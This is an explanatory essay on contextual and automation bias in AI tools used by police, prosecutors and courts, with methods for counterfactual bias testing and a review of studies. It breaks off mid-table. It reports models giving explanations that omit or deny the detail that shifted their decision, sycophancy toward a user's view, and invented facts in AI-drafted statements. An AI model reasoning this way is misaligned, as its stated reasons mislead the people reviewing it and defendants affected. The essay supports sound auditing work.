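# Contextual bias in AI-assisted criminal justice work and the limits of human review

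## Contextual bias, automation bias and the AI tools used in criminal cases

Police forces, prosecutors and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, summarise evidence, draft documents and estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. Agencies usually say that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. But both the software and the person may change an answer because of a detail irrelevant to the question. Forensic researchers call this contextual bias, and they measured it in fingerprint examiners years before police had language models (AI programs that generate text).

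### Where AI enters a case file

In a hypothetical but ordinary robbery, a man holds up a convenience store at night. A camera above the till records his face, and the cashier tells an officer what happened. Police run a still from the camera, called the probe image, through a face recognition system. The system compares it with a database, such as a collection of mugshots, and returns a list of possible matches, called candidate images. An examiner then picks one or none. In this case, the examiner picks a man with a robbery conviction from six years ago, and both his identity and the conviction go into the case file.

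The officer's body camera recorded the cashier, and Draft One, an Axon product, turns such recordings into draft police reports. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it shapes decisions on detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told local agencies in 2024 that it would not accept AI-written reports, according to OPB's *Clackamas County District Attorney's office looks to spend on new AI tools* (2026).

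Detectives then gather video, phone data and statements. Firms such as Truleo, whose "virtual crime analyst" The Record describes, sell software that condenses this material. For prosecutors, Thomson Reuters markets an assistant that summarises police reports to help assess the strength of a case and drafts charging documents. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) quotes a start-up, ProsecutionAI, that offers first drafts of charges and prosecution memos and promises to turn a day of work into an hour. In court, a judge deciding on bail or a sentence may see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

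One AI tool's output can become another's input. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) sort the tools they found into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and give examples of one program transcribing an interview and a second summarising the transcript. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) describe how an error in a witness statement can pass into the case summary, which the prosecution may rely on at sentencing after a guilty plea. In England and Wales, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea, so most cases never reach the cross-examination that might expose the error.

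### Contextual bias in forensic science

Contextual bias occurs when information that should not affect a judgement changes it, whether a person or a model is judging. The best-known demonstration is a small study, *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006), which gave six fingerprint experts eight pairs of prints each. Each expert had judged the same pairs in real casework years earlier, four as matches and four as exclusions (prints from different people), and did not know that they were old cases. Four pairs came with instructions but no case information. The other four came with case information that contradicted the expert's earlier verdict. For an old match, the expert might be told that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime; for an old exclusion, that the suspect had confessed.

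The experiment therefore had 48 trials, 24 of them with added context. In those 24, the experts changed four of their earlier decisions, which is the 17% that later papers quote. But they also changed two of the 24 decisions made without added context, and chance could easily produce a difference of two. In all four changes made with added context, an expert gave up a match after receiving information that suggested innocence. Information that suggested guilt, such as a confession, never turned an exclusion into a match. Five of the six changes involved pairs that outside experts had rated difficult, one expert made three of the six, and only two experts were consistent throughout. The experiment is good evidence that qualified examiners contradict themselves on difficult prints, but much weaker evidence of how much context contributes.

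DNA evidence has a better reputation for objectivity than fingerprints. Dror and Hampikian (2011) tested that reputation in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, using a mixture (a sample containing several people's DNA) from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but his testimony was inadmissible under state law without corroboration. The analysts on the case, who worked within that context, reported that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the context, to 17 analysts at one accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original report.

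The comparison was not randomised, so the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in many ways besides knowing about the plea deal. Dror and Hampikian also warn that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from real casework. The disagreement among the 17 is a more solid result, because they worked in the same laboratory, under the same guidelines and with the same data.

Neither study is enough on its own to establish contextual bias. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) list similar findings in toxicology, bloodstain analysis and digital forensics. They note that the effect tends to be stronger where the evidence is ambiguous, as with difficult prints, distorted bitemarks and inconclusive polygraph charts. A blurred still from a shop camera is also ambiguous evidence.

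### The test of task relevance

The definition depends on the phrase "should have no bearing," so it needs a test for what information that covers. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a United States advisory body, held that examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information. Task-irrelevant information is case information that does not help answer the specific question asked, even if it matters elsewhere in the case.

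*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) ties the idea to conditional independence, a notion from probability theory. Write H for the proposition that two pictures show the same man, E for what an examiner can see in them, and C for some further fact. C is irrelevant to the comparison if, once we know whether H is true, C tells us nothing more about what the pictures will look like:

P(E | H, C) = P(E | H), and the same when H is false.

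The old robbery conviction is irrelevant by this test because a criminal record does not affect how a man looks on camera, but the age of the mugshot is relevant because faces change. Dror and Hampikian made the same distinction when they withheld the plea deal from their 17 analysts but gave them the DNA concentration and the laboratory settings, which affect what a true match looks like.

The conviction may still make H more or less probable before anyone looks at a picture. Bayes' rule has a separate place for that:

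odds after the comparison = odds before it × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The examiner's job is to estimate the fraction on the right. If the conviction influences both terms, it is counted twice. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the rest of the evidence puts the odds at 1 to 100, that the conviction properly multiplies them by 5, and that the faces alone multiply them by 20. The result is even odds. If the examiner lets the conviction influence the comparison and reports a factor of 100, and the detective then counts the conviction again, the odds become 5 to 1, even though nobody has lied or learned anything new.

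Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question being asked. A judge may properly weigh a previous conviction when passing sentence, but a face examiner should not see it. A prison record showing that a man was in custody on the night of a robbery rules him out as the robber, but it doesn't help decide whether two faces match. Researchers can overlook this distinction too. Stewart and Kukucka showed members of the public a probe image and three candidates, none of them the real perpetrator, with biographical labels assigned at random. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% picked the man whose label mentioned similar past crimes, compared with the third or so that an even spread would give. However, they were deciding who committed the crime, and a record of similar crimes is not plainly irrelevant to that. The ratings of facial similarity are cleaner evidence of contextual bias, and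 the label had only a small effect on them. The man with similar past crimes was rated 3.53 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.14 for a man with a military record.

| AI output | Question | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search result | Do these pictures show the same person? | Camera angle, years between the pictures | Past convictions, a confession |
| Draft witness statement | What did the witness say? | The recording of the interview | The officer's theory of the case |
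| Evidence summary | What does the material show about each element of the offence? | The legal definition of the offence | The suspect's neighbourhood, if the offence has no link to it |
| Charging memo | Is there enough admissible evidence, and is prosecution in the public interest? | Whether the search was lawful | A name that hints at the suspect's race |
| Risk score at sentencing | How likely is this person to reoffend? | Past convictions | The confidence score from the face search |

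*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* raises a serious objection to withholding potentially biasing information, which is that the information might make the examiner's conclusions more accurate. Statisticians often accept a biased estimator because its estimates are closer to the truth on average. Stewart and Kukucka answer that an examiner who reaches the right conclusion from the suspect's record has contributed no expertise, while the court will assume that the conclusion came from comparing the faces. Their answer is strong when the examiner's report goes to someone who already has the rest of the file. It is weaker for a detective who must decide alone, that same night, which of three men to visit first, and who therefore needs the record, though preferably after looking at the faces.

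### Faults that contextual bias does not cover

An AI tool can be wrong or unfair even when no irrelevant detail is involved. A demographic difference in error rates means a system errs more often for one group than for another. The usual example is COMPAS, a risk score in which ProPublica reported racial disparities in 2016. Such a difference can be detected only by comparing many defendants' scores with what those defendants went on to do.

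Default bias is a model's tendency to favour one outcome whatever the facts or the role it is given. Pulvino and colleagues found it in GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-superseded OpenAI model, when they had it write more than 140,000 legal memos from 20 real police reports, expecting the suspect's race to matter. The model kept recommending prosecution, even when they asked for a defence lawyer's view or added a constitutional violation by the police to the report. A strong default bias can make a tool look free of contextual bias, because a model that always recommends prosecution will give the same answer whichever details a tester changes.

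AI drafts can also contain invented facts. Calder and colleagues recount that in a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, an AI-drafted witness statement described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. A reader with the recording can catch that kind of error, but contextual bias is harder to detect in the text because every sentence in a slanted memo may be true.

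### Automation bias, anchoring and the human decision

Automation bias is the habit of relying on what a system reports or leaves out instead of checking the evidence oneself. Omissions are the easier of the two to overlook. Critics quoted by The Record worry that overworked police and prosecutors will rely on AI summaries and miss exculpatory evidence (evidence that favours the defendant). If the summary of our robbery leaves out a receipt that puts the suspect across town, nothing in the summary prompts anyone to look for it.

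Anchoring, the pull of a first number or opinion on later judgements, can affect even a reviewer who reads everything. A prosecutor who reads the whole file may still end up closer to the draft memo's recommendation than if she had read the file before the memo. Anchoring and automation bias often occur together, as when fingerprint examiners lean towards whichever print a database search lists first.

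Agencies respond to all of these faults with much the same assurance, that a human makes the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a guide from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (JSCA), states as a principle that AI may support investigations and prosecutions but may never fully replace decisions that the law assigns to prosecutors, such as charging. There are good reasons for the rule. Statutes give these powers to named officials, a lawyer can cross-examine an officer but not a program, and a person may know things about the case that were never entered into the software. The rule is also convenient for agencies, which can buy a tool without changing who signs off on decisions.

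A reviewer's signature is weak evidence of how carefully they checked an AI output. National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026) mentions a prosecutor who resigned after filing an inadequately reviewed, AI-drafted brief that contained fabricated quotations. Two rates describe a reviewer better. The miss rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the wrong-overturn rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects every output has a miss rate of zero but a wrong-overturn rate of 100%.

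The safeguard also depends on the person and the software making mistakes in different cases. If both read the same file and it includes an old conviction, the conviction may bias them in the same direction, and the reviewer's agreement then adds very little. Forensic laboratories partly address this problem with blind verification, in which a second person checks the work without knowing the first result. This keeps the first result from influencing the second check, but the conviction can still do so unless someone also removes it from the second file.

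### What a language model does with a prompt

A risk score that runs on a fixed formula uses a short list of inputs, such as age and number of arrests. The defendant's street cannot directly affect the score because it is not one of the inputs. A language model, by contrast, processes everything the user or the software supplies in the prompt, including instructions, any role the model is to play, earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents. It treats all of this as one long sequence and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. It then selects one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation.

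If a prosecutor pastes the whole robbery file into the prompt, the model uses all of it to generate each word of the memo, including the street, the six-year-old conviction and the officer's comment that this is surely the man. Training may have led the model to give most of these details almost no weight, but no one has set that weight to zero, and a reader cannot tell from the prompt which details will affect the memo. An instruction to disregard the conviction adds a sentence to the prompt but does not remove the conviction from it.

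The way somebody phrases a request can also change a model's output, even when the facts stay the same. This is called a framing effect, and it can come from the request's wording, order or assigned role. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold, and a request to explain why the evidence supports a charge makes that view fairly clear. More capable models are not necessarily safer. Pulvino and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been too crude to pick up a hint such as a name that implies race, and that newer models could respond to hints it missed. They did not test this, but an agency can test its own model with a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one case file that differ only in the detail being tested.

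## Testing whether irrelevant case details change a model's output

A prosecutor's office can check whether a suspect's address affects a model's assessment of a robbery by running the same file twice with different addresses. One such counterfactual pair proves little, because a language model may give different answers to identical files. A useful test needs many pairs and a measure of that random variation. It also needs careful editing, because it is hard to change only one thing in a case file.

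### Writing the pairs

Before the first run, the tester should write down a question and a detail that has no bearing on it, such as "Did the suspect commit this robbery?" and the street where he lives. Anyone who waits and searches through enough results will find some detail that seems to have changed the output.

The test should use cases that could reasonably be decided either way. If the suspect's fingerprints are on the till and his face is clear on camera, changing his address won't change the model's answer, and the test will find no bias even if the model is biased. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which uses models as simulated jurors, asks reviewers to confirm that each case is controversial and that any statement from the defendant adds no decisive facts.

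The tester then replaces the street with another wherever it appears. Replacing is safer than adding, because an extra sentence also makes the file longer and draws attention to its subject. *PROSE* (2026), which builds altered versions of Chinese criminal cases, has a checklist that suits this step. It includes checking whether the other material facts are intact after the edit, whether the file now contradicts itself, and whether the change reads naturally.

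Even researchers can fail to change only one detail at a time. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, gave models Polish indictments for the theft of a phone and varied the defendant's education, but also changed his job and wage. One model gave law graduates an average sentence of 5.3 months and men with a technical school education 8.0, and nobody can tell which of the three details caused the difference. Having a model make the edits doesn't remove the problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had one model propose and write the changes for hiring, loan and university admission files. They discarded 42% of the proposed details in a quality check because the edits also changed something else.

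A few pairs should differ in a relevant fact. *PROSE* constructs such pairs, in which a new fact makes a guilty defendant innocent. If the model gives the same verdict in both cases, a default bias may be hiding any effect of the address.

Each version goes into a separate conversation, because presenting the versions together can hide bias. The model version, instructions and settings are the ones the office uses every day. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Neither model showed racial bias when given a pair of trial transcripts together and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty, but both gave White defendants higher probabilities of guilt than Black defendants when given each transcript alone. Perhaps the side-by-side comparison made the purpose of the test too obvious.

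### Separating the detail's effect from chance

Random variation can be large. In the Polish experiment, Mixtral, an open model, gave men sentences ranging from zero to 40 months for the same phone theft. Men averaged 8.9 months and women 6.6, but this is not clear evidence of leniency towards women, because the sentences varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

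In an invented example, the office prepares 200 pairs from old robbery files, with an address in a wealthy district in one version and an address in a poor district in the other. The model's verdict differs between the versions in 30 pairs, or 15%. To measure how often verdicts change by chance, the office also runs each of the 200 files a second time with nothing changed, and 12 verdicts differ, or 6%. The difference between the two rates is 9 percentage points, but with only 200 files, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

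The next step is to check the direction of the changes. In 24 of the 30 pairs, the poor address went with the guilty verdict, and in the other six the wealthy address did. Random variation has no preferred direction, so if the address had no effect we would expect about 15 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, measures the imbalance and ignores the 170 pairs in which nothing changed:

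(24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8

If both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10.8 or higher about 0.1% of the time. So the address almost certainly shifted this model's output towards guilt in files of this kind.

The two calculations agree. At a rate of 6%, random variation should produce about 12 changes, six in each direction. Subtracting those leaves 18 changes towards guilt and none away from it, which is 9% of the 200 pairs. Real results will rarely match this neatly. The office still can't tell which 18 of the 30 changes came from the address, or which verdict in a pair is correct.

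If the 30 changes had split 15 and 15, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the excess over the reruns would still be 9 points. The address would then make the verdicts less consistent without favouring either side. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats inconsistency as a separate fault from bias, and a defendant has reason to object to both.

Detecting small biases takes far more than 200 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues found shifts of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring decisions, and across their three tasks they tested each detail on between 766 and 2,500 files. With the office's 200 pairs, a 3-point shift would add six moves towards guilt to the 12 random changes. There would then be 12 moves towards guilt and 6 away from it, which gives a statistic of 2.0, and the office would wrongly conclude that the address was harmless.

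Testing many details creates the opposite risk. An office that tests 20 details at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of details, which here gives 0.25%, and the address result would still be significant at that level.

### What experiments on criminal cases have found

Hu and colleagues used the method on a larger scale than any prosecutor's office could. They took 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and varied 65 details, which had 161 possible values in total, to produce JudiFair, a set of 177,100 case descriptions. The details included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. They then had 16 models decide the sentences. They compared each altered document only with other versions of the same document, so differences between cases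 could not distort the result.

With temperature, the models' randomness setting, at zero, the sentence changed in more than 15% of documents on average. That figure includes changes that identical reruns would produce, so it overstates the details' effect. The evidence of directional bias is stronger. Hu and colleagues tested 96 values for each model, of which nine or ten should look significant at the 10% level by chance, and 14 of the 15 models tested at that temperature had more significant results than chance could explain. Demographic details had the strongest effects. When the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Both patterns also appear in research on human courts.

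Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' sentencing habits as well as the law. The average error was more than five years, so none of the models was accurate enough to be useful. Most were small or medium-sized and none was from the current generation, but the newer models in the sample were no fairer than the older ones.

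In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) tested models on murder mysteries instead of real judgments. They removed identifying details from the stories and then added the gender, race or relationships of the people involved. Every model they tested showed some bias. Relationships, especially hostile ones, disturbed the models' reasoning significantly more than race or gender, which had relatively little effect. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones, so an office can't rely on a model's size instead of testing it.

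Sun and colleagues repeated a mock jury experiment about an alleged sexual assault, using GPT-4o, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. The eight-page transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of accusers and the delay in reporting. Each model judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses in total. The models' estimates of guilt varied much less than people's, with standard deviations between 2.7 and 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 to 32 for the human jurors. The odds that a model returned a guilty verdict were still 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, a bias that the human jurors had also shown.

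That design calls for caution because the models had to answer nine questions before giving a verdict, including one about how worried they were about appearing racist, and no police or prosecution tool works like that. An earlier pilot without those questions also showed a bias against White defendants, so the questions probably did not create it.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for two psychological effects. The virtuous-victim effect is a tendency to rate people as more moral because somebody has harmed them. In Liu's mildest scenario for this effect, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The halo effect is a tendency to let one attractive quality, such as prestige, influence unrelated judgments. Compared with people, the models mostly showed a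 stronger victim effect and weaker prestige effects.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) report the clearest case of irrelevant details affecting a model less than professionals. They gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had joined a reconciliation commission or a defiant Serb who had mocked the tribunal, and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time for the remorseful defendant and 24 times out of 25 for the defiant one. The judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the remorseful defendant and every time for the defiant one.

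| Detail varied | People | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes defendant is sympathetic | Far fewer convictions upheld | No significant effect | Posner and Saran |
| Defendant is White | More guilty verdicts | More guilty verdicts overall; no significant effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of guilt | Sun and colleagues |
| Victim reports after 5 years, not 35 | Little effect | Higher odds of guilt (1.6 times) | Sun and colleagues |
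| Classmate breaks the student's iPad | Her moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | It rises 0.5 to 1.9 points | Liu |
| Employer sued for discrimination is prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high | Liu |
| Expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier | Liu |

The comparisons with people are rougher than they look in the table. Liu took the human figures from earlier studies with different scenarios and ran each prompt only ten times per model, even though one model's damages awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. In the war crimes experiment, only about eight judges received each version. The sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants differed in both nationality and remorse, so the judges may have been reacting to either.

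Still, precedent did affect GPT-4o's otherwise steady decisions in that appeal. The model upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported them and about 76% when precedent pointed the other way. The second figure is high enough that Posner and Saran suspect the model leans towards upholding convictions, which would also leave less room for sympathy to show an effect.

The studies disagree most about demographic details, which had the strongest influence in JudiFair but a weak one in the murder mysteries. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference, because an influence too small to change who a model names as the murderer could still shift a prison sentence by a few weeks. The experiments also used different models, countries and crimes. An office can't resolve the disagreement by choosing the study closest to its own work, because results for one task have so far been a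 poor guide to results for another. In Liu's scenarios, even the ranking of the models changed from one detail to another.

### Dialect as an irrelevant detail

A defendant's dialect can reveal his background even when the case file doesn't state his race. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported that models were more likely to convict defendants, and recommended harsher punishments, when the defendants spoke African American English rather than Standard American English. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the same models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described African Americans in fairly positive terms when race was mentioned openly. A test that changed only the defendant's stated race would therefore have missed this bias.

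Newer models show the same bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5, short texts with the same content in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and more likely to call it angry, by 15 points. Names had much weaker effects. A name associated with Black people made models only about one percentage point more likely to call someone aggressive, and slightly more likely to recommend hiring the person. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest for auditors to see.

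*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which used tweets, differs from the 2024 findings on one point. It found that naming the dialect openly often made the bias worse, whereas naming it had made the earlier models' output more polite.

Neither of these later experiments tested verdicts, so they don't show that a current model would convict more readily. Their results are more relevant to interview summaries. If a model describes a cashier or a suspect as angry because of his grammar, a prosecutor who never hears the recording may believe it. To test for this, an office has to rewrite a whole statement in the other dialect, and someone who knows both dialects should check that the meaning hasn't changed.

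### When a hostile relationship is evidence of motive

An investigator might object that Lee and colleagues have mistaken good detective work for bias, since a model that ignored a feud between suspect and victim would be a poor assistant. The objection is correct when the question is who committed the murder. A guilty suspect is more likely than an innocent one to have been hostile to the victim, so hostility is some evidence of guilt.

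It has less force when the other evidence in a murder mystery already identifies the killer, because a feud should not then shift the verdict to someone else. A relevant detail can still carry too much weight. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that feuds with the victim are three times as common among killers as among innocent suspects. Learning of a feud should then triple the odds of guilt. A suspect with a 20% probability of guilt, or odds of 1 to 4, would rise to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A model that goes to 75% has multiplied the odds by 12 instead of 3.

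Nobody has a reliable figure for how much weight a feud should carry as evidence of motive, so an office will do better to ask the model a narrower question, such as whether the phone records are consistent with the suspect's alibi. A feud has no bearing on where a phone was at nine o'clock, so if the model's answer changes when the feud appears in the file, the feud's relevance to motive can't justify the change.

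The same objection applies to other results. In the mock jury experiment, having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 18, but a court may have good legal reasons to hear about a pattern of conduct. One of Liu's scenarios compares a doctor and a receptionist who steal from patients, and a judge might reasonably regard the doctor's theft as a greater breach of trust. Before running their tests, Hu and colleagues dealt with this problem by excluding crimes in which the law makes a detail relevant. For instance, they did not test the effect of a defendant's occupation in bribe-taking cases. The statistics can show only that a detail changed the output, so someone who knows the law has to decide whether it should have.

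### Why the stated reasons can mislead a reviewer

Reviewers usually check a model's answer by reading the reasons that come with it. Lee and colleagues found that this check can fail, because all the models they tested produced statements that a detail was irrelevant to the judgment even though their conclusions shifted with it. This also weakens the motive defence, because either the feud was relevant and the stated reasons were false, or it was irrelevant and should not have affected the conclusion.

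Arcuschin and colleagues show that a model's explanation can leave out such an influence. One pair of loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds of the applicant's debts and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion, and each would look sensible to a loan officer who saw only that one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only about 12% of the responses where the decision changed.

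People also hide what influences their decisions. The federal judges in the war crimes appeal never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and a reader would have thought they were strictly following the law. Nobody can erase a judge's memory of a case and have the judge decide it again with a different defendant, but rerunning a model with that change takes minutes.

A statement in the model's output that the suspect's record played no part in a recommendation is not evidence that this is true. To check, a reviewer can run the file several times with the record and several times with it removed or replaced. Testing a single file will reveal only a large effect, so the main test, on many files, has to come before the office starts using the tool and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

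The readers who compare the reasons should not know which version they are reading. They can note which pieces of evidence each memo mentions, how much weight it gives them and whether it cites the detail under test. Arcuschin and colleagues count "not a factor" as a mention, and drop a detail from their list of hidden influences if more than 30% of the changed decisions mention it. That rule suits a search for influences that a model never mentions, but it would discard the pattern that Lee and colleagues found. An office should therefore count memos that deny the detail was a factor separately from those that admit it was.

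Pairs with the same verdict also need to be read. Lee and colleagues found extensive distortion in the reasoning even where the model kept the correct conclusion. In the robbery case, both versions of a memo might recommend a charge, but only one might mention the receipt that places the suspect across town. Counting verdicts would miss this difference, which would matter a great deal to the defence.

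## Testing whether the wording, order and role in a prompt change the output

A test for framing effects keeps the facts of the case the same and changes one thing about the request. The answer should stay the same, apart from random variation, which is measured by rerunning an identical request.

| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of evidence | The cashier's identification, then the alibi receipt | The receipt, then the identification |
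| Interim verdict | One rating after the whole file | One rating halfway through and another at the end |
| Role | "You are assisting a prosecutor" | "You are assisting a defence lawyer" |
| Hint | No opinion in the request | "We're fairly sure he did it" |

Hints are the easiest change to test badly, because a poorly worded hint can also change the task. A detective on the robbery might ask a model to "compare the suspect's account of Friday night with the phone records and the receipt, and list every point where they agree or conflict." The leading version adds one sentence at the start, "We're fairly sure he is lying about where he was," and keeps the rest the same. If the detective instead asked for "the points that show he is lying," a one-sided list would correctly follow the instruction. A third version, which opens with "We're fairly sure he is telling the truth," shows whether the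 output shifts with the hint in both directions or is biased against suspects regardless of the hint.

A defence memo should contain different arguments from a prosecution memo, so a test of whether the assigned role changes the output must use a question with the same correct answer for both sides, such as whether the officer had legal grounds for the search.

### The prosecution default in GPT-3.5-Turbo

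Pulvino and colleagues varied the role and the length of the request to produce their 140,000 memos. They took 20 arrest reports from three police departments, covering shoplifting, petty theft and drug offences. In each report they gave the suspect 30 different names, 15 common among Black men and 15 among White men, and stated his race. They also wrote a second version of every report with a planted legal flaw. The flaw was minor in eight reports, moderate in four, and severe enough to undermine the case in the other eight.

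Four prompts combined two roles with two lengths. The short prosecutor prompt asked for a memo recommending charges or dismissal. The long one specified the memo's sections, offered diversion (a programme in place of prosecution) as an alternative, and told the model to consider caseloads and resources. Every version went to the model 30 times under each prompt, and each memo came with a score. On a 100-point scale, anything above 50 pointed towards prosecution. The study's regression implies these averages:

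| Planted flaw | Prosecutor, short prompt | Defence, short prompt | Prosecutor, long prompt | Defence, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 85 | 80 | 74 |
| Minor | 85 | 83 | 76 | 70 |
| Moderate | 85 | 83 | 74 | 68 |
| Severe | 60 | 70 | 49 | 39 |

The assigned role never moved an average score across the 50-point mark. Race made almost no difference either. White suspects scored about half a point higher than Black suspects, in an experiment that could probably detect a gap of 1 to 2.5 points.

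The defence scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do. A defence lawyer can think the prosecution's case is hopeless and still expect charges. The long and short prompts also used different scoring scales and offered different outcomes. Without scores from human prosecutors for the same reports, nobody can say that 88 is too high for a case with no flaw. Some individual scores are hard to defend, though. The case of a student with a marijuana vape at school averaged 68.5, and that of a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods averaged 70.9. Many American prosecutors' offices divert or drop such cases.

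The severe flaws are the best evidence of default bias. Decisive facts counted too little, which is different from contextual bias, where an irrelevant fact counts too much. If the police had no lawful grounds for a search and a court will exclude the drugs they found, the prosecutor has no case left, not just a slightly weaker one. With the short prompts, the average still favoured prosecution after a severe flaw. The long prompts brought it below 50, though only just in the prosecutor's role.

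The model recommended prosecution in 36% of the memos that mentioned a legal issue, so missed issues do not fully explain its recommendations. In one report, the police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence. In another memo, written for a defence lawyer, it predicted charges while stating that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

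Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the model learned this tendency from its training text. Police reports, press releases and charging documents probably outnumber public writing by defence lawyers, and cases that prosecutors drop leave few documents. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Do newer models still lean towards prosecution?

Results from GPT-3.5-Turbo can't settle how current models behave because it is too old. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. The models had to choose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping a case: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, or an offence that did not warrant punishment.

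The clearest evidence that the models lean toward prosecution comes from a sample of 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, which they judged eight times. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 would have prosecuted about a quarter of the suspects whom the real prosecutors let go, but let go only about a tenth of those they charged. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about a fifth and less than a tenth.

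These models still erred towards prosecution, but that may be a reasonable default rather than a fault, because most of the published decisions were prosecutions. A model that predicts charges in a typical case will make more mistakes in that direction on a sample where three-quarters of cases did not end in charges. The benchmark also has no planted flaws or changes of role, so it can't show whether the models give decisive facts too little weight.

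The seven models had the most trouble identifying cases that prosecutors had dropped as a matter of discretion. On the full set, they averaged 0.39 out of 1 for these cases, compared with 0.59 for cases with insufficient evidence. (The measure, F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) An office that sends many minor offenders to diversion should therefore include cases dropped at prosecutors' discretion in its own test.

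A test also needs cases in which the answer a model is suspected of favouring would be wrong. When Posner and Saran gave their war crimes appeal to newer models, the models almost always upheld the conviction if precedent supported it, as GPT-4o had. Only the version in which precedent favours reversal can show whether a model is following the law or upholding convictions by default.

### Evidence order and interim verdicts

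The order in which a reader meets two pieces of evidence should not affect the conclusion. Bayes' rule shows why. The fraction that multiplies the odds, as in the face comparison earlier, is called a likelihood ratio (LR). For evidence A and B:

prior odds × LR(A) × LR(B, given A) = prior odds × LR(B) × LR(A, given B).

The second factor takes account of the first piece of evidence, so the two sides are equal even when A and B overlap.

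*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 meet this standard. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models read the passages in either order and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In about half the trials, they also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials with the basic instructions. The human figures come from an earlier experiment that used the same cases with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

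| Who rated | Interim rating? | Final rating, incriminating evidence first | Final rating, incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
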